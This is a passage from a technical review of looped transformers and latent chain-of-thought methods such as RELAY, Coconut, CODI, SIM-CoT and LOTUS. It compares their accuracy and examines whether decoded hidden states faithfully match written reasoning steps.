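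A short chain has few possible texts. If each token is one of two symbols, there are only n different chains of log₂ n tokens, and a wide circuit can check them all at once. A block of log n written steps therefore adds at most a constant number of layers. Looping has a strict advantage if TC^k contains problems that TC^{k−1} does not, which is a standard assumption in complexity theory.

Xu and Sato's 2025 paper lists three problems that favour looping in this sense: solving systems of linear equations, testing whether two groups can be completely paired off, one member from each, using only permitted links, and checking whether a string fits a fixed context-free grammar, the kind used to describe the syntax of many programming languages. About (log n)² iterations are enough for each problem. The claim that the same number of written steps is too few again depends on assumptions about circuits.

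For the 2026 comparison, Xu and Sato trained both kinds of model on four tasks that can be split into parallel parts. They trained the chain-of-thought models on steps from standard sequential algorithms.

| Task | Loop, 8 iterations | Chain of thought, 8 steps | Chain of thought, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining elements of a group | 100.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Graph reachability | 99.0% | 81.0% | 100.0% |
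| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.7% | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| Number of edits between two strings | 90.7% | 76.5% | 94.8% |

With eight iterations, the looped models came close to or beat chains eight times as long. On arithmetic, they reached 99.4% after four iterations. Trained loops can therefore solve these tasks in far fewer iterations than the standard algorithms have steps, so their iterations cannot match those algorithms' steps one to one. The table does not show that looping takes an eighth of the computation, because an iteration usually involves more computation than a written step.

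Chain of thought has the advantage when a problem calls for randomness. Some quantities, such as the number of ways to satisfy certain logical formulas, are very hard to compute exactly but easy to estimate from random samples. A model that samples its written tokens can use them as random choices. The looped models in Xu and Sato's analysis make random choices only when they output a token, so the computation between tokens is deterministic. In their experiments, chain-of-thought models sampled the valid colourings of a graph fairly evenly, while looped models repeatedly produced a smaller set of them.

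The matching theorem assumes that some counting problems have efficient randomised approximations but no efficient deterministic ones. This assumption is less secure than the circuit assumption, because many complexity theorists expect every efficient randomised algorithm to have an efficient deterministic counterpart. The proof also would not cover a loop that received random numbers as part of its input.

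Saunshi and colleagues' simulation covers a model that always writes its most probable token. But people often run language models with random sampling, so the same prompt can produce different chains of written steps. A deterministic loop can reproduce one of these chains but not the variation among them.

### Existing weights and learned weights

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The proofs use weights chosen by hand, and some of these constructions are impractical. In Saunshi and colleagues' simulation, the network that picks the most probable token has a width equal to the square of the vocabulary size, or about 16 billion units for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Xu and Sato's results allow a different model for each input length, so they do not guarantee that a single network works on problems of every size.

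Zhou and Lu state that they make no claims about learning. Saunshi and colleagues do train models to add numbers, but they report the best of three runs for each model because they want to know what the architecture can express. This is sensible for their purpose but provides little evidence of how reliably training succeeds.

Even when training produces a loop that gives correct answers, the loop need not follow the written steps. For example, a model can add eight numbers by keeping a running total or by adding them in pairs, and training that scores only the answer rewards both methods equally. If the loop has few iterations, there may be only enough for adding in pairs. Anyone who wants the iterations to follow a written solution has to provide enough of them and favour that solution in training, for example by penalising the model whenever an iteration's hidden state does not decode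 to its assigned step.

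## Training each loop iteration to produce one written step

RELAY, a method from Yu and colleagues, applies a penalty of this kind at every iteration. It is the most literal attempt at a one-to-one match, although readability was not its main purpose. Yu and colleagues had found that looped transformers do better than ordinary ones on problems longer than those in training. They wanted a looped model to write out correct solutions to long problems so that an ordinary model could learn from them.

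### Turning a written solution into targets

Their example is the written solution "3×2+6÷3=6+6÷3=6+2=8". Splitting it at the equals signs gives the problem and three steps, which they call rounds, so the loop runs three times.

A loop has the same number of positions in every iteration, but these steps get shorter as the calculation proceeds. The problem is eight tokens long, including its equals sign, and the steps are six, four and one. RELAY therefore moves each step to the right end of the eight positions and fills the rest with padding tokens.

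| Iteration | Target step | Tokens in the step | Padding tokens | Positions counted in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6+6÷3= | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 6+2= | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The last column follows from a mask M_t, a list of ones and zeros that determines which positions affect training. M_t is 1 wherever the target contains part of step t, and at the padding token just before the step, which marks where the step begins. It is 0 everywhere else, so the output at those positions doesn't affect training.

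Of RELAY's two output heads, the step head predicts the padded step after every iteration, while the answer head works only after the last one. If z̃_t is the padded version of step t, y is the answer and e_t is the hidden states after iteration t, the training loss is

L = L_ans + λL_iter, where

L_ans = CE(P(y | e_T), y), and

L_iter = (1/T) Σ_{t=1}^{T} CE(P(z̃_t | e_t), z̃_t) ⊙ M_t.

CE stands for cross-entropy, which is low when a head gives the correct token a high probability. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the loss at each position by the mask, which removes positions marked 0. The number λ sets the weight of the steps relative to the answer. Yu and colleagues used λ = 1 and saw no need to tune it.

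Because every iteration uses the same weights, this loss favours a block that can turn any line of a solution into the next. For arithmetic, such a block carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression.

Giving each iteration its own target seems to matter. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a small experiment in which every iteration of a loop had to predict the same token. The cosine similarity between the hidden states after the first and last iterations rose from 0.47 to 0.82 (1 means the vectors point the same way), and the model's results got worse.

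### Accuracy on longer problems

Yu and colleagues tested RELAY on three tasks. In the arithmetic task, each step rewrites the expression with one more operation carried out. The second task is to find the edit distance between two strings, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Each step is a row of the table that the standard algorithm fills in. The third task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the longest selection of numbers from a list that rises from left to right. Each step covers ten numbers from the list and gives, for each one, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends with it.

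| Task | Number of iterations | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Number of operators | Up to 15 operators | 15 to 25 operators |
| Edit distance | Length of the shorter string | Up to 30 | 30 to 40 |
| Longest increasing subsequence | Length of the list divided by 10, rounded up | Up to 100 numbers | 100 to 120 numbers |

They compared the aligned loop with an unaligned loop, which learned only from final answers, and with an ordinary model that wrote a chain of thought. All three models were small, with three layers and 256 numbers in each hidden state. Each learned all three tasks together from a million problems per task, and a tag at the start of each prompt identified the task.

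All three models solved nearly every problem of the lengths used in training. Both looped models did far better than the ordinary model on longer problems, and the aligned looped model did better than the unaligned one. Requiring readable steps therefore didn't reduce accuracy on these tasks.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the steps. The aligned loop used half the learning rate of the unaligned loop. Training for the unaligned loop and the ordinary model also put ten times as much weight on edit distance and five times as much on subsequences as training for the aligned loop did. Positions in the ordinary model could attend only to earlier positions, while those in both loops could attend in both directions.

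Yu and colleagues also checked the individual steps. For lists of 105 numbers, a correct solution has 11 steps, one more than any solution in training. Each step consists of ten numbers and a delimiter. The table gives the range of accuracy across the ten numbers for some steps.

| Step | Aligned loop | Ordinary model's chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.89–0.92 |
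| 8 | 1.00 | 0.79–0.82 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.27–0.50 |
| 11 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.09–0.45 |

The ordinary model still placed the final delimiter correctly 98% of the time, so it had learned the format of a solution much better than the calculation. For lists of 101 numbers, its first ten steps were at least 98% accurate, but its eleventh was almost always wrong, including the delimiter. It may have stopped after ten steps, the most it had seen in training. The aligned loop's accuracy stayed at 99% or above.

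Across all three tasks and all test lengths, more than 90% of the tokens in the aligned loop's steps were correct. However, a long solution can be 90% correct and still contain many errors. The edit-distance table for two 40-letter strings has 1,600 entries, so 90% accuracy would leave 160 of them wrong. The figures for individual steps are more convincing, but they cover only the subsequence task.

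### Teaching an ordinary model from the loop's steps

In RELAY's second stage, the trained looped model solves problems longer than those it was trained on, and its steps are decoded into written chains of thought. Yu and colleagues mixed these with some of the original problems to make 100,000 examples per task. The looped model generated about 57% of the arithmetic examples, 39% of the edit-distance examples and 27% of the subsequence examples. They trained the ordinary chain-of-thought model further on this mixture.

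Its accuracy on long problems rose substantially, and in some cases slightly exceeded the loop's. But its training now covered problems of that length, so the loop was the only model that had generalised to problems longer than those it was trained on.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues had the ordinary model generate its own chains for longer problems, then trained it on those with correct answers. This helped very little, which they attribute to chains that reached the correct answer despite wrong intermediate steps. But the comparison favoured RELAY, because the self-generated chains only covered arithmetic up to 20 operators and lists up to 105 numbers, while the loop's chains covered the full test range.

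The second stage shows that the decoded steps are accurate enough to use as training data. It does not make the ordinary model's written steps match its internal computation steps, because the training doesn't tie the written steps to particular layers or hidden states.

### How close RELAY comes to a full match

In their 2025 preprint, Yu and colleagues describe the aligned loop as "both accurate and interpretable". The experiments support this for the order and content of the steps, but do not test the steps' use or completeness.

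RELAY fixes in advance which iteration goes with which step, so its results cannot come from searching for a convenient match. But the loss does not prevent the model from computing later steps early. In 3×2+6÷3, the first iteration could calculate both 3×2 and 6÷3 and store the second result where the step head does not read it. The head would still produce "6+6÷3=" and then "6+2=". RELAY therefore sets the order in which results become readable, but the model may have computed some of them earlier.

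There is good evidence that the hidden states contain the content of the steps, because the step head can do little to compute the steps itself. It receives only the hidden states from the current iteration, and the paper's diagrams show it as a single linear layer. But Yu and colleagues compare the decoded steps only with correct solutions, so the experiments do not measure how often the steps would reveal the source of a wrong answer.

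Yu and colleagues do not report editing a hidden state and following the effects, so their work does not answer the side-reading objection that a model may never use what the decoder reads.

Such experiments are feasible. *Inside the Loop* (2026) reports that probes could decode a loop's intermediate results as it followed a chain of links, and that interventions showed the model used those results. That loop was trained without step supervision, so the finding does not show what RELAY's loop does.

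Whether a written step contains everything needed for the next one depends partly on the task. Arithmetic steps do, but in edit distance, each row depends on the letters of both strings as well as the previous row. RELAY's loop receives the strings only once, so its hidden states have to carry them, but the decoded rows contain only distances. The subsequence task requires even more hidden storage because a new length can depend on numbers and lengths from any earlier step.

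Much of this hidden information may be harmless, since a reader can look at the problem and the earlier steps. But the hidden information means that the equation D(f(e)) = g(D(e)), in which each written step determines the next, can hold only for arithmetic. Even for arithmetic, the mask can leave most positions unconstrained. In the third iteration of the example, six of the eight positions have no target. For a list of 105 numbers, the mask includes only 12 of more than 100 positions.

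Making the same hidden states store the problem and display a step may also reduce performance. In *TraceViT*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used intermediate grids as step targets to train a looped model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver has to infer how one coloured grid turns into another. These targets lowered the score from 62.3% to 61.6% when the loop received the puzzle once, but raised it from 63.9% to 65.5% when the loop received information about the puzzle's examples and objects at every iteration.

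Liu and colleagues suggest that step targets overwrite information that later iterations need. The pattern fits that explanation, but the differences are about three and six puzzles out of 400. RELAY's arithmetic steps would avoid much of the problem because they repeat the unfinished part of the expression.

### Passing only the readable step to the next iteration

A loop can meet the use and completeness requirements by design if each iteration receives only what the decoder produced. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a loop in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*. Their model is given a network of formulas and has to find the value of every variable. For example, one formula might set x₂₃ to x₇ + x₄₂. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap round to 0 after 22.

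After each iteration, their model converts the hidden state at every position into four readable entries: the kind of token, the variable's name, the operation and the value. It chooses the most likely symbol for each entry, turns the symbols back into embeddings and discards the original hidden state. If x₇ is 20 and x₄₂ is 2, an iteration can fill in 22 as the value of x₂₃, and the next iteration receives that 22 along with the rest of the problem. Hidden information can still affect the calculation within an iteration but cannot pass to the next one.

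Altabaa and colleagues trained their models on networks of up to 32 variables and tested them on up to 128. An ordinary chain-of-thought model handled only about 40. A looped model that had step supervision but passed its full hidden states between iterations did better, though its accuracy slowly declined as the networks grew. The looped model that passed only symbols did better still, and became almost perfect when the researchers also inserted wrong values during training so that it learned to correct them.

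They think that small errors build up in ordinary hidden states and that converting the states to symbols removes these errors. Making the readable part the only channel improved generalisation on this task. But the method depends on a set of entries designed for the task, and it is much less clear what the entries would be for a legal argument or a medical diagnosis.

The steps also differ from those of a normal written solution because one step may contain many results that a person would write on separate lines. The model is trained to produce, by iteration t, the value of every variable that can be calculated in t rounds.

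The model learned to correct wrong values, so it may also undo a researcher's edit. An unchanged answer would therefore not show that the answer does not depend on the readable values.

### Whether the steps remain without supervision

Training might teach a model to display the right steps without relying on them. One way to check is to stop rewarding the steps and see whether they remain. Shapiro (2026) did this in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model. Shapiro turned the middle 12 of its 24 layers into a loop that receives the encoded prompt again at every iteration after the first.

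The task was to follow a list of rules such as "Ben passes to Max" and "Max passes to Eve" for a given number of steps. At first, training required the first iteration to produce the first name in the chain, the second iteration the second name, and so on. The model's output layer, rather than a separate step head, decoded every iteration. For the last 1,000 updates, training scored only the final answer.

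After those updates, 625 of 640 decoded states (97.7%) still contained the correct name. Shapiro takes this as evidence that the model solves the problems step by step. This evidence may be weak, because 1,000 updates might be too few for the model to stop computing steps it no longer used. If the last phase included chains of different lengths, it would also have kept rewarding the steps indirectly, since the answer to a two-step problem is the second step of a longer one.

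Shapiro got stronger evidence by running the loop for up to eight iterations on three-step problems. The extra iterations produced the next correct name in the chain in 357 of 384 cases (93.0%), and the model repeated its answer in only one case. It had evidently learned a repeatable operation close to "apply the rule once". This still doesn't show that the readable name is the only information passing between iterations.

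The operation worked for chains about one and a half times as long as those in training. After training on chains of up to 12 steps, accuracy was 97.7% at 12 steps, 70.3% at 18 and 10.9% at 22. Accuracy also depended on wording. The model got only 17.4% of problems right on a version written in different sentences before any training on that version, and further training raised this to 86.0%.

Shapiro also trained the same base model to write out its steps. Both versions trained on chains of up to eight steps. The writing model got 127 of 128 problems right at ten steps, 13 at 11 steps and none at 12 or more, while the loop averaged 53.1% on chains of 11 to 14 steps. The writing model's sudden drop may have occurred because longer chains did not fit within the experiment's cap on response length. The written responses had a median length of 96 tokens at every depth.

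### Choosing the number of iterations

In both experiments, the researchers set the number of loop iterations. Yu and colleagues calculated it from the problem, for example by counting operators. This works when the length of the solution is obvious from the question, but nobody can count the steps in a mathematical proof before finding it. The ordinary chain-of-thought model had to determine when to stop without being given a step count.

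Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that too few iterations may leave the reasoning incomplete and too many may be redundant. They also say that written steps of varying length make consistent supervision difficult, and that it is uncertain whether the approach works beyond structured reasoning tasks.

Shapiro tried to train a component to choose the number of iterations and largely failed. The component chose correctly for 70 of 768 problems, even though the model answered 759 of them correctly when given the right number. The prompt included the number of steps, so this should have been an easy case. A wrong choice is also harmful in this model because each extra iteration moves past the answer to the next name.

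Another approach is to relax the pairing. Liu and colleagues require the steps to appear in order but let the model spend more than one iteration on each. They first calculate C_{t,k}, the error if iteration t has to match step k. The total cost of reaching step k at iteration t is then

V_t(k) = C_{t,k} + softmin(V_{t−1}(k−1), V_{t−1}(k)).

The two options in the brackets are to move on from the previous step or to stay on the same one. Softmin is a smooth version of the minimum, so training includes every permitted schedule but gives more weight to the better ones. With six iterations and three steps, the model might use two iterations for each step on one puzzle and four for the first step on another.

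Flexible pairing scored 65.5% and a fixed schedule scored 64.4%, a difference of about four puzzles. Flexible pairing suits problems whose steps need different amounts of computation, but it loses part of the one-to-one match between steps and iterations. Someone reading the loop would know the order in which the steps should appear, but not which iteration should contain each step.

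## Training groups of hidden vectors to match written steps

RELAY gives every written step its own iteration. Other training methods link written and hidden reasoning more loosely, by matching written tokens to layers, written steps to thought vectors, or each step to a block of positions that a loop updates several times. One of them matches only the end of the reasoning. Most of these methods start from pretrained language models and use school-level word problems rather than RELAY's synthetic tasks, so they give a better idea of how much matching lowers accuracy.

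### Matching layers to a teacher's tokens

The earliest of these methods has no loop. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a model to reason from layer to layer instead of from word to word. They began with a teacher, a model that had learned to write out its steps. A teacher with L layers that writes T intermediate tokens produces a grid of L × T hidden states. Deng and colleagues kept one state per layer, moving roughly along the diagonal of the grid. The state from layer l comes from token

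t_l = min(⌊1 + Δ(l − 1)⌋, T),

where Δ sets how many tokens to advance per layer. If Δ is 2, layer 1 supplies its state at the first token, layer 2 its state at the third, and layer 3 its state at the fifth.

A student model first learns to answer from the question and these teacher states, which replace the student's own hidden states just after the question. An emulator then learns to predict the teacher states from the question alone, with each layer predicting one state. Finally, Deng and colleagues join the two models and train them together on answers. The method therefore pairs each layer with a token, and several layers may be paired with tokens from the same equation.

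Some problems have more than one correct chain of steps. To add 30 books and 25 books, the teacher model might generate 30+25 or 25+30, and an emulator that averages the two would predict a state that fits neither. So Deng and colleagues had the emulator select from several candidate states, each labelled with the token the teacher would generate. Before the final training stage, these labels looked much like the teacher's steps, but the combined emulator and student solved only 9.4% of validation problems. After the final stage, they solved 21.9%, but the labels no longer made sense. When the emulator was frozen and only the student was trained, accuracy was 13.0%.

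Accuracy more than doubled once training no longer required the hidden states to match the teacher's steps. This suggests that requiring a match can lower accuracy, but the emulator's prediction errors may have contributed as much to the lower score. The final system still got only 22% on the GSM8K test, compared with 44% for the same model with written steps and 17% without them.

The number of layers also limited the method's accuracy. When multiplying two five-digit numbers, a 24-layer model got 96% right and a 12-layer model got 10%.

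In *LoRi*, Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) match the statistics of the teacher's and student's hidden-state sequences in a shared low-dimensional space. They report accuracy approaching that of written reasoning. The method is meant to preserve the overall structure of the reasoning, which does not require any particular state to stand for any particular step.

### Replacing written steps with thought vectors

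Coconut, Hao and colleagues' method of feeding hidden states back as inputs, trains a model in stages. Stage k replaces the first k written steps in each training example with k × c thought vectors, where c is 2 on GSM8K. For (7+5)×2−4, the first stage replaces 7+5=12 with two vectors and keeps 12×2=24 and 24−4=20 as written steps. The second stage has four vectors followed by 24−4=20, and the third has six vectors and no written steps. A last stage keeps the six vectors and removes any remaining written steps, so a five-step solution also gets six vectors instead of two per step.

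With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8K, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for direct answers. Accuracy fell to 14.4% when Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained on six vectors from the start. When they kept the stages but replaced the thought vectors with identical pause tokens, accuracy was 24.1%, so part of the improvement over direct answers comes from the training schedule.

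This schedule may not preserve the match between vectors and steps. A Coconut model given only two vectors should write the remaining steps. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that it often went straight to the answer, perhaps because later stages of training had erased what it learned in earlier ones. When they kept mixing in examples from earlier stages, the model wrote the missing steps again. They also report that its accuracy with no written steps rose from 34.09% to 41.06%, although one table in their paper still lists the repaired model at 34.09%. If the higher figure is right, preserving the match improved accuracy, the opposite of what happened in Deng and colleagues' experiment.

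Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, did away with the stages. A single model serves as both teacher and student. As teacher it writes out the steps and then the answer, and as student it produces six thought vectors and then the answer. Training compares the two at one position, the colon in "The answer is:". If the model has M layers, the loss for this comparison is

L_KD = (1/M) Σ_{l=1}^{M} |h^l_teacher − h^l_student|,

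and training changes only the student's states to reduce it. The teacher's state at the colon has gathered information from all the written steps through attention. CODI therefore matches the end of the hidden reasoning to the end of the written reasoning, and leaves the six vectors in between without targets.

GPT-2 got 43.7% with this loss and 24.5% without it. Shen and colleagues also had to delete the last written step from the teacher's chain. When that step was present, the student's accuracy fell to 31.7%. The teacher could copy the answer from that step, so the teacher's state at the colon would contain little about the earlier reasoning.

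Intermediate results nevertheless appeared in the vectors. On problems the model answered correctly, Shen and colleagues compared the top five tokens from each vector with the reference steps. They found the right intermediate results 97.1% of the time on one-step problems, 83.9% on two-step problems and 75.0% on three-step problems. In their worked example, a vector with no obvious meaning separated each result from the next. Training can evidently produce step-like contents without explicitly requiring them, a finding that Dilgren and Wiegreffe later examined in more detail.

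Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, assign a written step to every hidden vector. They had found that Coconut's accuracy generally improved with up to four vectors but fell as low as 12.5% with five. In the failed model, the vectors had become nearly identical and decoded mostly to numbers, without the plus and minus signs.

Their remedy is a second language model, a decoder that takes part only in training. It receives thought vector z_k and has to write step k. If y_{k,t} is the t-th token of that step, the step loss is

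L_step = −Σ_k Σ_t log p(y_{k,t} | z_k, y_{k,1}, …, y_{k,t−1}).

The decoder can do this well only if z_k contains information about the step, so the loss also changes how the main model forms its vectors. After training, the main model runs without the decoder, though people can still use the decoder to read the vectors.

This comes closer to a one-to-one match than Coconut or CODI, because the k-th vector always belongs to the k-th step. The evidence about what each vector contains is weaker than in RELAY, because the decoder is a full language model and also sees the correct earlier tokens of the step during training. If the second vector held only "12" and "×2", the decoder could do the multiplication itself and write 12×2=24. When Wei and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter model a larger decoder, the model's accuracy fell slightly. One possible reason is that a stronger decoder needs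 less information from the vector.

SIM-CoT raised Coconut's accuracy with GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% for written reasoning. With larger models, written reasoning was still much more accurate.

### A block of positions for each step

LOTUS, which Fan and colleagues introduced in June 2026, combines step targets with a loop. The model places 150 blank positions, in six blocks of 25, between the question and the answer. Each block corresponds to one written step, and each position in the block corresponds to one token of that step. If a step is shorter than 25 tokens, the remaining positions have no target. Six blocks are enough for 99% of the problems.

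All 150 positions go through the model together. If E holds their learned starting embeddings and Q is the question, then

h^(0) = f(E | Q), and h^(t) = f(E + h^(t−1) | Q) for t = 1, …, 6.

Here f is the entire language model, not a block of a few layers, and h^(t) denotes the hidden states at the blank positions after iteration t. "| Q" means that these positions can attend to the question in every iteration, so they do not have to store it.

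After the sixth iteration, the model's own output layer O turns each state into a prediction for one token. If T_{i,j} is token j of step i and N is the number of tokens with targets, the step loss is

L_step = (1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{6} Σ_{j=1}^{25} CE(O(h^(6)_{i,j}), T_{i,j}).

The model then makes a final pass over the answer positions, which can attend to the question and to the states h^(6). If z_m is the hidden state at answer position m and A_{m+1} is the next answer token, the answer loss is

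L_ans = (1/|A|) Σ_m CE(O(z_m), A_{m+1}),

and the total is L = L_ans + 0.05 L_step.

Training proceeds in stages, as in Coconut. Each stage turns one more written step into a block and adds one more iteration, so there are as many iterations as blocks throughout training. However, the loss does not assign a step to any iteration.

### How separate targets can give one coherent answer

The step loss scores each token separately, so a model could mix solutions when a problem has several valid ones. Suppose someone runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. One solution is 3×3=9 and 9×60=540, and another is 3×60=180 and 180×3=540. A model that gives some probability to both might rank 3 above 60 at one position and 180 above 9 at another, and its first block would then decode to "3×3=180".

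A model that writes its steps avoids this because it sees each token before choosing the next. The LOTUS step loss instead treats the probability of a whole chain as a simple product,

p(T | Q) = Π_i Π_j p(T_{i,j} | Q),

with no term for how well the tokens fit together.

Fan and colleagues reply that LOTUS never has to pick a chain from these probabilities, because it computes the answer from the hidden states. The loop computes those states jointly, so a state in one block can depend on the contents of other blocks even though their targets are separate. The step loss only has to make the right tokens reasonably probable at each position. The answer loss then favours combinations of states that lead to the correct answer.

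They tested the separate roles of the answer loss and the step loss by training with each alone and applying the output layer to the final states. The reference token ranked first 70.9% of the time with both losses, 9.4% with only the answer loss, and 9.1% with only the step loss.

The last figure is surprising because the step loss trains the model to predict exactly these tokens. Fan and colleagues attribute it to the missing connection between blocks and the missing link to an answer. But adding an answer loss cannot raise the best possible score on the step loss, so the model trained on steps alone must have failed to learn, or failed to generalise, something it could have represented. The experiment shows that the two losses work much better together in practice, but it is less convincing as a test of the theory about why they do.

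### Accuracy, speed and the number of iterations

LOTUS almost closed the gap with written reasoning at three billion parameters, where earlier methods had fallen behind. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.1% | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| CODI | 42.0% | 52.7% | 60.8% |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
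| LOTUS | 44.1% | 57.3% | 70.0% |
| Written reasoning | 42.7% | 58.4% | 71.5% |

On three other sets of mathematics problems, the largest LOTUS model averaged 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for written reasoning. Some of its lead over CODI and SIM-CoT may come from other differences in training. LOTUS starts from a model already trained to write out its steps, and it retrains every weight, while Shen and colleagues trained CODI by adding a small set of adjustable weights.

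The largest LOTUS model took an average of 133 milliseconds to reason about each problem, compared with 339 for written reasoning, 163 for SIM-CoT and 88 for CODI. Including the time to read the question and write the answer, LOTUS took 181 milliseconds and written reasoning took 384. When the training solutions used full sentences instead of equations, the reasoning time was 141 milliseconds for LOTUS and 964 for written reasoning, and their accuracy was almost equal, at 68.1% and 68.4% respectively.

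Scores rose with the width of the blocks, then levelled off. Models with one position per step scored 49.7%, those with five scored 67.5%, and those with 25 or 30 scored 70.0%. With a single position, the step loss covers only the first token of each step, so the lower score does not show that one vector is too small to hold a step.

Fan and colleagues trained separate models with two to six iterations. They also ran the model trained with six iterations for fewer or more than six.

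| Iterations | Model trained with this number | Model trained with six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 22.7% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 7 | – | 69.3% |

The model trained with two iterations did much worse than the six-iteration model stopped after two, and worse than a model that answers directly. Its low score must therefore reflect some difficulty in training as well as a lack of depth.

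The steady rise in the last column could have two explanations. The loop could work through one step per iteration, so that two-step problems would be solved after two iterations and three-step problems after three, or every iteration could improve all the steps a little. Accuracy broken down by the length of the solution would help to separate the two. The seventh iteration changed accuracy by less than a point, which points towards the second explanation. In Shapiro's loop, by contrast, an extra iteration usually moved past the answer to the next name in the chain.

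### The cost of supervising each step on schedule

The most useful experiment for judging the drawbacks of a strict match compares applying the step loss at different times. Fan and colleagues ran it on the three-billion-parameter model with two ways of decoding the states. Direct readout uses the model's own output layer. The other method uses an auxiliary decoder like the one in SIM-CoT, a full copy of the language model that reads all 25 states in a block and writes out the step. Every version also includes the answer loss.

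| Supervision of the hidden states | When it applies | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.3% |
| CODI's loss at one position | – | 64.4% |
| Direct readout | At each iteration | 68.2% |
| Direct readout | After the last iteration | 70.0% |
| Auxiliary decoder | At each iteration | 69.9% |
| Auxiliary decoder | After the last iteration | 68.4% |

Waiting until the end to supervise was better by 1.8 points with direct readout, while supervising at each iteration was better by 1.5 points with an auxiliary decoder.

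For the auxiliary decoder, "at each iteration" clearly means that it reads block 1 after iteration 1 and must produce step 1, reads block 2 after iteration 2 and must produce step 2, and so on. RELAY uses the same schedule, but here each step has its own positions. In the version that waits, all six steps are due at the same time, and none is tied to a particular iteration.

For direct readout, Fan and colleagues say that they read the hidden states at every iteration, but neither their description of the experiment nor their appendix on training specifies which blocks had targets at which times. They may have used the same schedule, with block t due at iteration t. In that case, the score fell by 1.8 points because steps and iterations had to match strictly. Or they may have supervised all six blocks at every iteration, so that the model had to show step 6 after one iteration. The score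 would then have fallen because the whole chain was required too early, which is nearly the opposite of working step by step.

Their explanation fits the first possibility better. They suggest that waiting until the end lets the early blocks "refine fully". Early blocks couldn't do that if their only target came at an early iteration, but they could if they also had one at the end. For the auxiliary decoder, they suggest that earlier targets help by shortening the path from the loss back to the states that training has to change. The decoder makes that path longer, so earlier targets could help more there.

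Neither difference is large. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so 1.8 points is about 24 questions and 1.5 points about 20. The scores of the two best versions had standard deviations of about 0.9 points across three training runs. Fan and colleagues don't report standard deviations for the versions those two beat.

A strict schedule therefore seems to lower the score by at most two points in this setting, and perhaps not at all with a suitable decoder. This loss is much smaller than Deng and colleagues' result would suggest, and is consistent with the small benefit Liu and colleagues found from letting steps take a variable number of iterations. Both versions with supervision at each iteration still beat the unsupervised loop, by 4.9 points with direct readout and 6.6 with the auxiliary decoder.

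The result may not hold for smaller models. With GPT-2, the auxiliary-decoder version, which uses a strict schedule, scored 35.5%, while direct readout after the last iteration scored 44.1%. At one billion parameters, the scores were 55.4% and 57.3%, respectively. Fan and colleagues compared schedules only at three billion parameters, so either the decoder or the timing could be responsible for the lower scores.

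Even the strict version does not enforce a full match between written and internal steps. As with RELAY, the model may work out a step before the iteration where its target applies. Block 1 also goes through five more iterations after its target, and no step loss keeps it readable during them, so an observer would have to read each block at its target iteration.

### What the blocks contain

Direct readout gives good evidence about what the hidden vectors contain. On the test questions, the reference token ranked first 70.9% of the time and in the top five 85.8% of the time. These figures count every token in a step, including easily predicted ones such as brackets and equals signs, and don't show how often a whole step is correct.

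They also count a valid alternative as an error. In one problem, a farmer has 16 eggs, uses three and then four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The reference steps are 16−3−4=9 and 9×2=18. The first three blocks of LOTUS began with 3+4=7, 16−7=9 and 9×2=18, which is an equally good solution with one more step.

The auxiliary decoder's results show how much a decoder can add to what it reads from the hidden vectors. It ranked the next reference token first 84.3% of the time when it received the correct earlier tokens of each step, but only 64.5% of the time when it had to continue from its own output. Some of the drop comes from errors that put later tokens out of place, but the reference text clearly contributed a good deal to the higher figure.

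Fan and colleagues also searched the readout for solutions absent from the training data. For each of 341 training questions, they used another language model to find a second correct chain, then looked for numbers that appeared only in that chain. For example, one question concerns a bus driver who works two hours a day, driving at 12 kilometres per hour for three days and 9 for two. The training solution first adds up the hours, while the alternative calculates daily distances of 24 and 18 kilometres. Both 24 and 18 appeared in the readout, with peak probabilities of 0.77 and 0.14.

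Across all questions, 64.0% of these numbers ranked in the top five at some position, and 15.3% ranked first. This is a generous test because a number could appear at any of 150 positions. A control by Fan and colleagues showed that the model gave unrelated numbers much lower probabilities, but they did not report how often those numbers reached the top five.

If the finding is right, the hidden states contain parts of several solutions at once. This may help the model, but it makes the states harder to interpret, because a reader who finds two valid chains cannot tell which one led to the answer. The same problem arises when the model is wrong. On a question about a download that takes 160 minutes, the last block's readout contained both 160 and 180, and the model answered 180. Fan and colleagues note that the model can answer correctly even when a readout is noisy, and they describe the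 readouts as diagnostic. They did not alter the states to test which of the readable numbers affected the answer.

### Whether step targets make a model use its vectors

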